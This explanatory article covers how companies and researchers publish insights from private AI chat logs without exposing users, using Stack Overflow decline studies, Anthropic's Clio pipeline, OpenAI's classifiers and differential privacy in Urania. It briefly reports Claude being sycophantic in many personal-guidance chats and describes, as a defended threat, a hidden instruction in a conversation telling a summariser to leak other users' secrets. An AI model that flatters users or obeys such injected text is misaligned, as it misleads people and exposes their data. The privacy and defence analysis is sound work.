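# Returning insights from private AI conversations to public knowledge without exposing users

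## What private AI conversations hold that the public does not see

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub Copilot answer questions in private sessions. People used to ask many of these questions, especially those about programming, on public websites, where the replies stayed online for anyone to search. The companies that run the assistants now hold an enormous record of what people ask, what goes wrong and what works, and the public sees almost none of it. Researchers, companies and some users are trying ways to return part of that knowledge to the public without exposing the people it came from.

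When an update to a library stops a programmer's software from building, she may paste the error message into an AI assistant, try several suggestions that fail, report each result, and find a setting that works after forty minutes. The next person with the same fault cannot find her answer because no search engine indexes the conversation. Had she asked on Stack Overflow, the largest public question-and-answer site for programmers, a later reader would have found the fix along with comments, objections and perhaps a warning that it stops working from version 3, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*. Stack Overflow (2026) describes the same loss among coding agents, assistants that carry out programming tasks largely on their own. In its example, an agent in San Francisco spends twenty minutes on a bug that another in London solved five minutes earlier.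 The example is partly advertising, since the company was launching a product to prevent this, but the loss is plausible.

The public could get usage patterns and reusable findings from a million sessions like hers. A usage pattern is a fact about what many people use an assistant for, such as the share of coding conversations about failed builds or a jump in questions about one library in the week of its update. A reusable finding is something a user learned that other people could apply, in this case the setting that fixes the build.

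Privacy protection removes much more value from reusable findings than from usage patterns. An analyst looking for usage patterns can discard everything rare and lose little. But a reusable finding may appear in only one conversation, and its value depends on details that might also identify the person, such as the version number, the exact wording of the error, or the unusual hardware. A method that publishes only what hundreds of people have in common would show that builds were failing but omit the fix.

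Nobody outside the companies can count the findings. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction*, give a rough idea of how often users do work that might produce one. They labelled 491,685 user messages from 128,569 coding and writing conversations in public transcript collections, and found users elaborating, testing, revising or extending an idea in 4.9% of the messages. The rate ranged from 5.4% to 15.2% in the coding collections and from 1.5% to 5.2% in the writing ones, plausibly because errors and runnable tests prompt programmers to voice their doubts. These rates don't measure findings, since a user can test an idea and be wrong, or work out something already in textbooks. The 4.9% is also only a usage pattern, so readers of the study learn that people work things out in these conversations but not what they worked out.

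### The decline of public questions

Much of the evidence that people have moved from public forums to private AI sessions comes from Stack Overflow. Posting there had already been falling for years, from about 110,000 posts a week in 2016 to about 60,000 in 2022, so a simple before-and-after count would be misleading. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) therefore compares the site with four others where ChatGPT should have had less effect. Users of two of them, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, had no official access to ChatGPT. The other two, Mathematics Stack Exchange and MathOverflow, cover university and research mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT handled poorly at the time.

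Their method, difference-in-differences, asks how far Stack Overflow departed from the course of the other sites after ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. In simplified form, the model is:

log(posts on a site in a week) = site effect + week effect + β × treated + error

The site effect accounts for each site's usual volume of posts, and the week effect accounts for holidays and other shocks common to all the sites. "Treated" equals 1 for Stack Overflow after the release and 0 everywhere else. The estimate of β was −0.163, which means posts fell by an average of about 15% over six months (1 − e^(−0.163) ≈ 0.15). The effect grew as people took up ChatGPT and levelled off at around 25% by the end of April 2023. The paper treats 25% as a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably drew some posts away from the comparison sites too. The result for questions alone is weaker, a fall of 10%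 that is significant only at the 10% level.

The quality of posts did not drop; del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no effect of ChatGPT on the votes posts received in their first five weeks, and the share of badly rated questions stayed flat. Posting fell among experienced users as well as beginners. It fell by a little over a fifth among people with 1 to 100 earlier posts, by about 15% among those with more than 100, and by 8% among first-time posters.

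*Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, published in *Information Systems Research*, counts questions and finds a similar drop, averaging 14.09% and reaching 27.88% by May 2023. The two studies disagree on quality. This one found that the average quality of the remaining questions rose substantially, mostly because simpler and weaker questions were more likely to disappear, and partly, the paper argues, because ChatGPT saved people time, which they spent asking better ones. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues concede that votes are a coarse measure, so some of the disagreement may be about what counts as quality.

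Both estimates describe ChatGPT's first half-year and are now history. Cornelißen gives the monthly counts since, from Stack Exchange's public database:

| Month | New questions on Stack Overflow |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The database leaves out deleted questions, and its figures change with the date of the query. The July count was 1,442 in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), but 1,175 in Cornelißen's later query. The count is clearly falling, but it is harder to say how much of the decline is due to AI. The count had nearly halved before ChatGPT existed, and many programmers blame the quick closing of questions and the rough treatment of newcomers. Researchers can't simply extend the 2024 comparison to the present,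 because capable models have since become available in Russia and China and can now do mathematics. The comparison sites therefore no longer show what would have happened without AI, which is why del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ended their comparison when they did.

### Whether the lost questions were worth keeping

A sceptic can reply that most of the questions that vanished were repetitive. The best evidence is a working paper by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, summarised in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*. They analysed roughly 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023 and called a question novel if its topic tags had never appeared together before. After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, about 10,669 a month, while novel ones rose by 3.9%, about 1,672 a month. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) also found that questions became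 longer and more difficult after the release, although the shifts were small (question length rose by 6% of a standard deviation in six months). Stack Overflow made a similar case for itself in an October 2026 statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). The company said that 64% of respondents to its developer survey visit less often for simple questions, but that developers also report asking more advanced ones.

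Even the study that found no drop in quality contains some support for the sceptic. It found that the programming languages with the most public code, which ChatGPT had presumably learned best, tended to lose the most posts.

But "repeat" is too broad a term here. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite an estimate that duplicates make up only 3% of posts. Tags are also a crude test of novelty, because a new fault between two old tools, like the one that broke the programmer's build, would count as an existing topic. The reassurance that hard questions stayed public is also out of date. The increase in novel questions that Sharma and Li measured in 2023 was larger than the total number of questions in September 2026. Some hard questions may have moved to GitHub or to forums run by individual projects, which these counts do not cover.

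If an assistant can answer a question from what its model already contains, anybody can get the answer by asking, so another public copy adds little. This is probably true of a large share of everyday questions. The exception is a session that produces new knowledge, as when a user runs the code, reports what broke and establishes something that was in no training text. Such sessions may be a small part of the traffic, but their findings are the most worth returning to the public.

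### Four routes back to other people

Insights from private AI conversations come from the conversation log, a company's stored record of a session. It contains the user's messages and the assistant's replies, often with uploaded files, account details and the time. In coding work, it can easily include an employer's secrets. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company does not train AI models on the stored contents of private code repositories, but the prompts and code snippets it does use may come from work inside one.

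Information in a conversation log can reach other people in four ways. A company can train a model on the log, publish aggregate insights, or publish the transcript, and the user can write up what she learned.

AI companies already train models on users' conversations on a large scale. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default.

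Under an opt-in policy, a company uses a person's data only if she agrees, while an opt-out policy covers everyone who doesn't refuse, including users who never open the settings page. Accounts of Anthropic's 2025 policy change apply these labels differently. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) records a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) presents the change as a choice that existing users had to make by October 8 to keep using Claude, with the company keeping data for five years if they agreed. King and colleagues, working from policies of May 2025, had already counted Anthropic among the companies that train on user data by default.

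Even if the programmer's log goes into training, it adds nothing to the public record. If the next model learns her fix, the company's other customers benefit, though outsiders cannot easily check whether it did. There is still no page to find, link to, date or correct, and a reader cannot see that the fix came from one person's machine or that it broke two versions later. The company decides who may use the model and at what price, and competitors cannot learn from the log. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this advantage compounds, because a firm that learns from its own users while public forums decline ends up with data its rivals cannot get. Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, worry that closed chatbots leave open repositories short of new contributions.

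An aggregate insight is a published statement that combines many conversations into one count or description without quoting any of them. An example is "a tenth of coding conversations this month concerned failed builds". Privacy depends on how many people the statement covers, so a description of three conversations can identify someone without naming her. Some publishers add differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the result would be almost as likely without any one person's data. Aggregates work well for describing usage patterns. Whether they can convey a working fix depends on how much detail they keep.

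Published transcripts contain the whole conversation, including any fix for the user's problem. WildChat and LMSYS Chat, which are among the collections that Chen and colleagues analysed, are examples. The obvious precaution is to delete or mask names, email addresses, phone numbers and other direct identifiers. The remaining details can still allow re-identification, which means linking a record stripped of names to the person it came from. For example, a colleague could recognise the user from a transcript that mentions an obscure library, a small employer and a product deadline, even if it contains no name.

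In a write-up, the user states the finding and leaves out the rest of the conversation. Forum posts have always been a kind of write-up, but writing them takes effort, and people have less reason to do it once the audience has gone. In two 2026 projects, the assistant writes the draft. In Stack Overflow for Agents, which opened as a beta in June, a coding agent first searches a shared store for a known solution. If the store has none and the agent solves the problem, it drafts a post saying what was broken, what it tried, what worked and why. Other agents and developers with the same problem then report whether the fix worked for them. Mozilla.ai describes a similar store in *cq exchange*, although at launch only its own staff could add to the public part, and everyone else's findings stayed in private areas.

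Stack Overflow instructs the agent to show the draft to its user before publishing. Privacy depends heavily on this review. For example, a programmer has to notice that the error message she pasted in contains the name of her employer's server.

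## Having an AI summarise conversations behind layered safeguards

An aggregate insight doesn't depend on the user's willingness and care, as a write-up does, because the company already holds the conversation logs and can have an AI model summarise them. Anthropic has documented its version of this in unusual detail, beginning with *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the system the company now calls Anthropic Insights.

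Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Tamkin and colleagues judged such guarantees hard to apply to free-text descriptions and relied on several imperfect protections in a row. For example, if three checks each missed one private detail in ten and their misses were unrelated, only one detail in a thousand would get past all three, but many more would get through if the checks tended to miss the same things. Tamkin and colleagues identify correlated failures as a remaining risk, and the risk is real here because Claude models carry out three of the four protections.

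The other half of Anthropic's case is that publishing nothing does harm. Tamkin and colleagues argue that people need to know how AI is used to govern it well, since no test before release can anticipate every use, and that Anthropic should publish its findings even though competitors can learn from them too. Two years later, Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) put the point more bluntly, saying that "sharing no data at all leaves the world navigating this technological change blind".

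### From a conversation to a cluster

In this invented example, the programmer whose build broke works for Pell, a twelve-person firm that makes software for vets. Her build failed after she updated a library called Corvane, and the error log she pastes into Claude includes the name of a Pell server. All the details about Pell are private under Clio's rules, which define private information as anything that could identify a person or a small group or organisation. Tamkin and colleagues give a 15-person business as an example.

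Clio begins with a random sample of conversations. If hers is in it, Clio records a fixed set of details about the conversation, called facets. Some, such as the number of messages, need no AI. For the rest, a Claude model reads the transcript and answers a question, sometimes from a short list of permitted answers. The open-ended questions matter most for privacy. For these, the prompt tells the model to answer in at most two sentences and leave out names, places, phone numbers, email addresses and all proper nouns. Asked what the user wanted, the model might write that she "asked for help with a build that failed after a library update". This leaves out Pell, but also Corvane, which another programmer would need to know.

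The model doesn't always follow its instructions. In one of the paper's examples, taken from the public transcript collection WildChat, a user asked how to make a father character in a Minecraft mod, and the summary kept the names of both the game and the mod. Both names disappeared at a later stage, when the conversation was placed in a cluster titled "Assist with video game development, from coding to creative design".

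Next, a second and much smaller model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It works from the summary rather than the conversation, so details that the summary omits can't affect the result. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It places k centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. In doing so, it tries to make this total small:

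Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ(i)‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i and μ(i) is the centre of the cluster it belongs to. The programmer's summary is grouped with others about builds that failed after updates. Anthropic adjusts k to the size of the sample and keeps the exact values secret, because abusers could use them to work out how much coordinated activity they could carry out before it formed its own cluster.

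The third stage is a release threshold. Clio drops a cluster unless it contains enough conversations and enough different accounts. Both minimums are necessary because one person with 300 conversations about her divorce would pass a test that only counted conversations. Suppose the programmer's cluster has 240 conversations from 215 accounts, so Clio keeps it. If k-means had grouped her with only three colleagues who had the same problem, Clio would have dropped the cluster.

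A larger Claude model then names and describes the surviving cluster. It receives 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 closest ones from outside, so it can identify what sets the group apart. It writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words, again under instructions to include nothing private. The programmer's cluster might be named "Fix build failures after software dependency updates".

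Finally, another prompt has Claude rate each cluster's name and description for privacy from 1 to 5. A 1 means the text could identify a person or a very small group, and a 2 means it could identify a particular company, school or community. A 3 means it might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, which Anthropic considers acceptable. Clio removes clusters that fail. The programmer's cluster mentions no company or product and would probably get a 5.

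Because a large run produces thousands of clusters, Clio also arranges them in levels. Claude proposes broader headings, merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to a heading and renames the headings to fit. The number of clusters shrinks by the same factor from each level to the next, (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1)) for L levels. With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 at the top and three levels, the factor is a tenth, so the middle level has about 100. An analyst could find the programmer's cluster under a debugging heading, which is itself under software development. The only trace of her conversation is the one it adds to the cluster's count.

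The computing is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost of a run on 100,000 conversations at $48.81.

These protections apply to research. Anthropic also runs a version of Clio to catch abuse, which omits the minimum sizes and the final privacy check and lets staff trace results to individual accounts. The company used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* tells users about this version and says that only a small number of authorised staff can see the results. Users who trust the published summaries therefore still have to trust the company with the log of their conversations.

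### How Anthropic tested it

Anthropic staff checked the output of each stage by hand. They compared 200 real conversations with Claude's summaries, half chosen at random and half flagged as possibly harmful, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The most common error was leaving out some of the subjects in a long conversation that covered several. The reviewers also examined 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters and found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their cluster.

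A second test covered the whole pipeline. Staff wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude generate narrower topics and then 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the chats without knowing their categories, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the chats in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language, but only 84% on a separate set of chats about harmful subjects. The paper suggests this was partly because Claude was evasive when generating them.

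I expect artificial chats to be tidier than real ones, which wander and change subject. The test also only required Clio to recover broad topics. Anthropic has since cautioned that these accuracy figures do not apply to facets about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which the 2024 paper did not validate.

To test privacy, Tamkin and colleagues had the AI auditor rate text from a sample of 5,000 conversations at three stages. It gave about 10% of the raw conversations a 1 or 2, which counts as private. That share fell to about 1.5% after the first summaries. Nearly all of Claude's cluster descriptions scored 5, a few scored 4 and none scored lower.

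The fall from 10% to 1.5% is good evidence that the instruction to omit private details mostly works. The final result of no failures is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts clusters, of which there are far fewer than 5,000. There would be about fifty if each held 100 conversations, the figure used in the paper's cost estimate. Finding no failures among fifty clusters would be compatible with a true failure rate of several per cent. The auditor used in the test is also the pipeline's last safeguard, so any kind of private detail it cannot recognise would pass both.

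The paper tests the auditor separately on 1,237 cluster descriptions. About half were real and contained nothing private, and the rest were real descriptions to which staff and AI models had added invented private details. The auditor classified 98% correctly. But the people who added those details knew what a private detail looks like. An attacker trying to get a particular person's information through the pipeline poses a different problem, and none of the 2024 tests included such an attacker.

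### OpenAI's fixed categories

OpenAI took a more restrictive approach in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). The study sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. An internal AI tool called Privacy Filter first removed personal details. Other models then sorted each message into categories the researchers had written in advance, using up to ten earlier messages for context. Nobody on the team read these messages. To check the sorting, the researchers compared the models' choices with human ones on WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication.

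Clio has a model write new text about people's conversations, and any of that text could reveal private details. OpenAI's classifiers can only choose labels from a list. The longest list had 333 entries, nearly all of them standard work activities from a US government database, and none can contain a detail such as the name of a veterinary software firm. But the study could only count uses that were already on its lists. If thousands of people had begun using ChatGPT for something new, the classifiers would have put those conversations under "other" or in the nearest category, whereas Clio might have given them their own cluster. Anthropic now recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is and open-ended clusters to learn what each category contains.

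Chatterji and colleagues also compared how people in different occupations use ChatGPT, which required outside data. A vendor held public employment information for about 130,000 users in a data clean room, where two parties can run agreed calculations on their combined data without seeing each other's records. A committee of six co-authors and then the data partner had to approve each query, and no result could describe fewer than 100 people. If the sample had 99 anaesthesiologists, they would appear only under a broader heading such as medical professionals.

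The study found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of use, and computer programming only 4.2%. An earlier Anthropic study had put programming at about a third of work-related Claude conversations. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the gap partly to differences between the two products' users and partly to the Claude study's narrower sample. A usage pattern from one company describes that company's customers and may not hold for AI users in general.

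OpenAI excluded deleted conversations, users who had opted out of model training, users who gave their age as under 18, and users who were not logged in. Excluding those who opted out of training respects their choice about a related use of the data, but it also leaves the most privacy-conscious users out of the results.

### Letting outsiders ask the questions

Companies can publish a great deal this way, including findings that embarrass them. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed a million conversations and found that about 6% were requests for personal guidance. Anthropic reported, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of such conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported before the November elections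 that about 0.01% of US conversations were requests for advice on whom or what to vote for. These facts are useful, and nobody outside the company could have produced them. But Anthropic chose the subjects, and readers cannot tell which others it studied and left unpublished.

Anthropic tried to address this in a pilot that began in February 2026. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026), published that August, describes three outside groups that designed their own studies: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic believes no AI company had previously let outsiders run public, independent studies on its usage data.

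Each group wrote its own facets, and Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped adapt them for the tool. Because the researchers would never see a Claude conversation, they first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the transcripts. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff then approved the final design, and the company ran and paid for the analysis. Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 conversations on Claude.ai, the ordinary chat product. METR's results came from about 250,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. All the samples came from consumer rather than business accounts and dated from April and May 2026. The Claude Code users had all opted in to letting Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Anthropic mentions no such condition for the other two samples.

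The output was a set of tables. Stanford's *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 891 clusters across 17 facets. Each cluster had a description, the number of conversations, and a breakdown by the other facets, so the researchers could see, for example, how long conversations about legal matters tended to be. They could not read the conversations in a cluster.

The agreements let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The groups were free to publish findings that the company disliked. Anthropic asked for some corrections to the draft papers, and says these corrections concerned how the papers described the tool.

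Before handing over any results, staff read every cluster. They withheld or edited those that described how users had got around Claude's safeguards, and told the researchers why. Anthropic gives the amounts as shares of the open-ended clusters it reviewed:

| Study | Clusters redacted or removed | Conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
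| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Oxford's figures leave out one facet, which Anthropic removed completely because it suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading clusters. Shao and colleagues write that Anthropic also removed conversations that broke its usage policies, but the company says it shared most of the clusters about violations and held back only those that explained the methods. The redactions are small by either account, but they leave the released data incomplete for measuring how often people misuse Claude.

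### What the three groups found

The Stanford researchers had a model sort the tasks people bring to Claude into four levels of stakes, based on how hard a mistake would be to undo, who would see it and how much damage it could do. Of the conversations with a task to assess, 44% involved "consequential" work, such as a delicate email to a client, and 12% involved "high stakes" work, such as a contract or a regulatory filing. Legal and financial guidance had the largest high-stakes share, at about 24%.

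Anthropic overstated this result when it said that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks. The 56% figure excludes the 34% of conversations that had no task to assess. Including those, the share is about 37% (0.56 × 0.66), which is still large enough to cast doubt on the earlier idea that people mostly give AI tasks that don't matter.

Shao and colleagues also found that the user led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations, and that high-stakes conversations averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for the most trivial tasks. About half of conversations had friction, meaning anything that slowed the user down, such as a vague request or an invented fact.

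The friction results come closest to a reusable finding. When users challenged the model's reasoning after a problem, the outcome was productive in 81.5% of cases, and when they corrected a factual error it was productive in 76.8%. Rewording a request tended to work less well. Readers could apply these results when an assistant gets stuck, but they are advice about using AI rather than anything users learned about tax or broken builds. The approach itself may not cause the better outcomes, since people who can challenge the model's reasoning probably know more about the subject to begin with.

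All these numbers depend on an AI model's labels, which the researchers had limited ways to check. For each facet, they labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their answers with the model's. The two agreed 56% of the time at first. The team then rewrote the prompts until agreement reached 100%, but they tested the new prompts on the same ten conversations, so the final figure shows only that the prompts fit those examples. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not validate the labels against Claude conversations and expect some to be wrong.

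Oxford and METR had only early results when Anthropic announced the pilot. The Oxford group found that users tended to be more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and to push back where it refused or disagreed. It also found that states such as absorption and frustration formed patterns similar to those in a separate study of ordinary web browsing. Neither result shows whether Claude influences users or users influence Claude, since a cheerful user may well prompt a warmer reply.

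METR wanted to know how much time coding agents save. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) describes an earlier attempt, which used one month of sessions from seven of its staff and an AI judge checked against only 34 known task times. The pilot gave METR far more sessions, from before and after the release of a new Claude model, but METR could not read them. Early results suggest that newer models save substantially more time. Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take without AI also correlated with real times from an earlier study of developers. This is only limited reassurance, because a judge that doubled every real time would correlate perfectly and still exaggerate the savings.

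### Who decides what to ask

Anthropic released the three sets of results to the public exactly as the researchers had received them, after a team at Imperial College London audited the data for privacy. Anyone can now check Stanford's calculations or look for patterns that the three groups missed. But answering a new question about the conversations requires another run, which only Anthropic can perform.

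The pilot did let people outside the company choose some of the questions. Anthropic says its partners pursued research it would not have thought to design. METR's question, however, overlapped with Anthropic's own *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Such overlap is still valuable, since an outside group can reach a different answer from similar data.

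Anthropic picked the three groups, partly because it already knew and trusted them. It approved each design and ran each analysis, and its Societal Impacts team had the final say on what data to share. Anthropic says it did not steer studies towards flattering results. Its agreements protect partners who publish unwelcome results, but they don't help researchers the company never invites. Others who are interested can now fill in a form, but the company found the pilot slow and labour-intensive, mostly because of the human review that protects users. In August it had not decided how many more studies it could support.

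## Publishing only results with a mathematical privacy guarantee

Human review slowed Anthropic's pilot, but the company needed it because nobody can prove how much private detail Clio's automatic safeguards let through. Differential privacy researchers want proof that people's data stays protected even if an AI model fails to follow its instructions, and even if an attacker already knows almost everything about the people in the data.

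*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) criticises Clio because nobody can state exactly what its privacy prompts guarantee, and because the prompts may work differently when the company changes the model. The paper accepts that they can work reasonably well.

Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use differential privacy, according to NIST, the US standards agency. However, most of its tools were designed for numbers, and Clio does not use it. Urania, which Google researchers published six months after Clio, was the first attempt to apply differential privacy to summaries of AI conversations.

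### What the guarantee promises

The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record, such as the programmer's conversation about her failed build. M is the procedure that turns a dataset into a published result, using some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

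Including her conversation can make any published result at most e^ε times as likely, plus a small allowance δ. The same limit applies to leaving it out, because the two datasets can swap places in the formula. The allowance covers rare cases in which the main limit fails, and researchers often set it at one in a million.

The definition makes no assumption about the attacker. Suppose a competitor of the programmer's employer, Pell, thinks there is a 50% chance that her conversation was in the study. By Bayes' rule, seeing the published result multiplies the competitor's odds by the ratio of the two probabilities in the formula. If δ is zero, that ratio can't exceed e^ε, even if the competitor has read every other conversation in the dataset.

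| ε | Largest change in the odds (e^ε) | A 50% suspicion can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 | 51% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 21 | 1.3 billion | almost 100% |

Calling a result "private" therefore tells readers little unless the publisher states ε. A system with ε = 21 satisfies the definition of differential privacy but guarantees almost no protection. NIST was also concerned about vendors who promise that their software makes re-identification impossible, and it published Near, Darais and colleagues' *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) to help organisations assess such claims.

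Even a small ε doesn't stop people from learning general facts that apply to the programmer. If a study found that nearly all veterinary software firms used the Corvane library, a reader could guess that Pell did too, and the guess would be just as good if she had never used an AI assistant. Early privacy researchers hoped to prevent such inferences too. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) describes how intuitive goals like this one proved impossible and argues that differential privacy spread because it offered a more modest guarantee that was rigorous and achievable.

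### Adding noise to a count

Suppose 240 conversations in a study are about builds that failed after an update. Publishing the exact number carries a risk, because an attacker who can account for 239 of them learns that there was one more. The Laplace mechanism adds a random number x to the count, drawn from a distribution with this density:

(ε / 2) × e^(−ε|x|)

Small errors are the most likely, and each further step from zero divides the probability by e^ε. If the company publishes 243, the noise was 3 if the programmer's conversation was in the data and 4 if it wasn't. Noise of 3 is e^ε times as likely as noise of 4, which is the most the definition allows. For any other published figure, the ratio is either e^ε or its inverse.

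The published count falls within 3 of the true count 95% of the time at ε = 1, and within about 30 at ε = 0.1. The noise doesn't depend on the size of the count, so an error of 30 matters a good deal for a count of 240 conversations but hardly at all for one of 24,000. The noise increases with how much one conversation can change the results. If each conversation can add 1 to each of five counts, every count needs five times as much noise.

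A differentially private result keeps its guarantee no matter what anyone does to it, as long as they don't go back to the original data. This property, called post-processing, lets engineers build larger systems from noisy counts. The company can round the 243, put it in a chart, or give it to an AI model to write about. Even if an attacker takes control of that model, it can't reveal the original conversations because it never received them.

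Releasing more results weakens the guarantee. Under the rule known as composition, ten counts of the same conversations at ε = 0.1 each have a combined ε of 1. The ε values have to add up because averaging repeated results cancels out the noise. If the company published the count 100 times with fresh noise, each at ε = 1, a reader could average the results and recover the 240 almost exactly, and the combined ε would be 100. But when each conversation belongs to only one cluster, counting every cluster has the same combined ε as counting one.

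Noise on the counts is not enough when the published words come from the conversations themselves. If a company listed every keyword with a noisy count, the appearance of "Pell" would show that somebody had mentioned the firm, whatever number stood beside it. A release threshold deals with this by dropping any word whose noisy count is too low. Urania uses whole-number Laplace noise that can't go beyond a limit τ in either direction, and publishes a word only if its noisy count is above τ. When each conversation contributes one word, the limit is:

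τ = (1/ε) × ln[(e^ε + 2δ − 1) / ((e^ε + 1) × δ)], rounded up

For ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the threshold τ is 14. A word that appears in only one conversation has a true count of 1, so it passes only if the noise is exactly 14, which happens about four times in ten million. A fix that only one programmer found would therefore almost never pass. If each conversation can contribute five words, ε and δ must both be divided by five, which raises the threshold to 66.

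A company can avoid this kind of threshold by choosing the words in advance from public sources. The list then reveals nothing about users, so the company only has to add noise to the counts.

### How Urania summarises conversations

Urania starts much as Clio does, by having an AI model read each conversation. The model records the topics, the user's intention and some keywords, and summarises the conversation in one sentence of up to 20 words. Its instructions also include recording important names and organisations, so it might well write down "Pell". Clio forbids this at the same stage, but Urania can allow it because the notes never leave the company's systems. A second model turns the summary into an embedding, as in Clio.

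Urania then groups the embeddings with a private version of k-means. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a paper about attacks on these systems, explains that in ordinary k-means, one unusual conversation can in theory pull a cluster's centre far towards itself, so the clusters could reveal that the conversation was in the data. The private version limits that influence and outputs only the centres. Urania assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but never publishes the assignments, which could not be differentially private.

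Next, Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters whose noisy size falls below a minimum. Sometimes the noise lifts an empty cluster above the minimum. Urania then picks keywords for it at random, so a published topic can occasionally describe no conversations.

Urania describes the surviving clusters using a list of about 200 permitted keywords. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, describe three ways to choose the keywords. In the first, an AI model suggests a few for each conversation. In the paper's version, Urania keeps the suggestions that pass a release threshold, and a model cuts these from, usually, several thousand to 200.

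The second way replaces the model's suggestions with word statistics. It favours words that are frequent in one conversation but rare in the others, then applies the same threshold and cut. Liu and colleagues recommend it where giving an AI model direct access to the conversations would itself raise privacy concerns. The third way starts from public data (WildChat in their experiments), so it reveals nothing about the private conversations. They also tried a hybrid that let a model add words from private conversations to the public list if enough conversations supported them.

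For each cluster, Urania takes a sample of conversations and has a model choose up to five words from the list for each one. It counts how often each word was chosen, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the words with the highest totals. The programmer's cluster might end up with "software", "debugging", "build" and "libraries". Finally, a model given only these words writes a topic name of at most ten words and a two-sentence description.

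The last step is the main difference from Clio, which gives the model 50 summaries of real conversations at that step. If someone hid an instruction in a conversation telling the model to repeat other users' secrets, Urania's final model would receive neither the instruction nor the secrets. Each conversation can raise the counts of at most five keywords, by one each. Knop and Liu call this kind of guarantee "mathematical, not heuristic" because it would hold even if every model in the system behaved badly.

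By composition, Urania's total ε is the sum of the ε values for clustering, cluster sizes and keyword counts, plus the ε for the keyword list if it is taken from private data. In the setting that Liu and colleagues label "high privacy", these values are 2, 1, 1 and 1, for a total of 5. At that level, an attacker's suspicion could rise from 50% to 99.3%. This is a worst-case limit, and a real attacker would probably learn far less, but the guarantee is much weaker than the label suggests.

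A much smaller ε is possible with enough data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM…* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) uses Urania on 2.1 million real conversations in which people created or edited images with Google's Gemini, and reports a total ε of at most 0.04, with δ equal to zero.

Random sampling probably accounts for much of this, because an attacker can't be sure that a given conversation was in the sample. For example, if each conversation had a 1% chance of being included, an analysis with ε = 1 on the sample would have an ε of ln(1 + 0.01 × (e − 1)), or about 0.017, for the whole collection.

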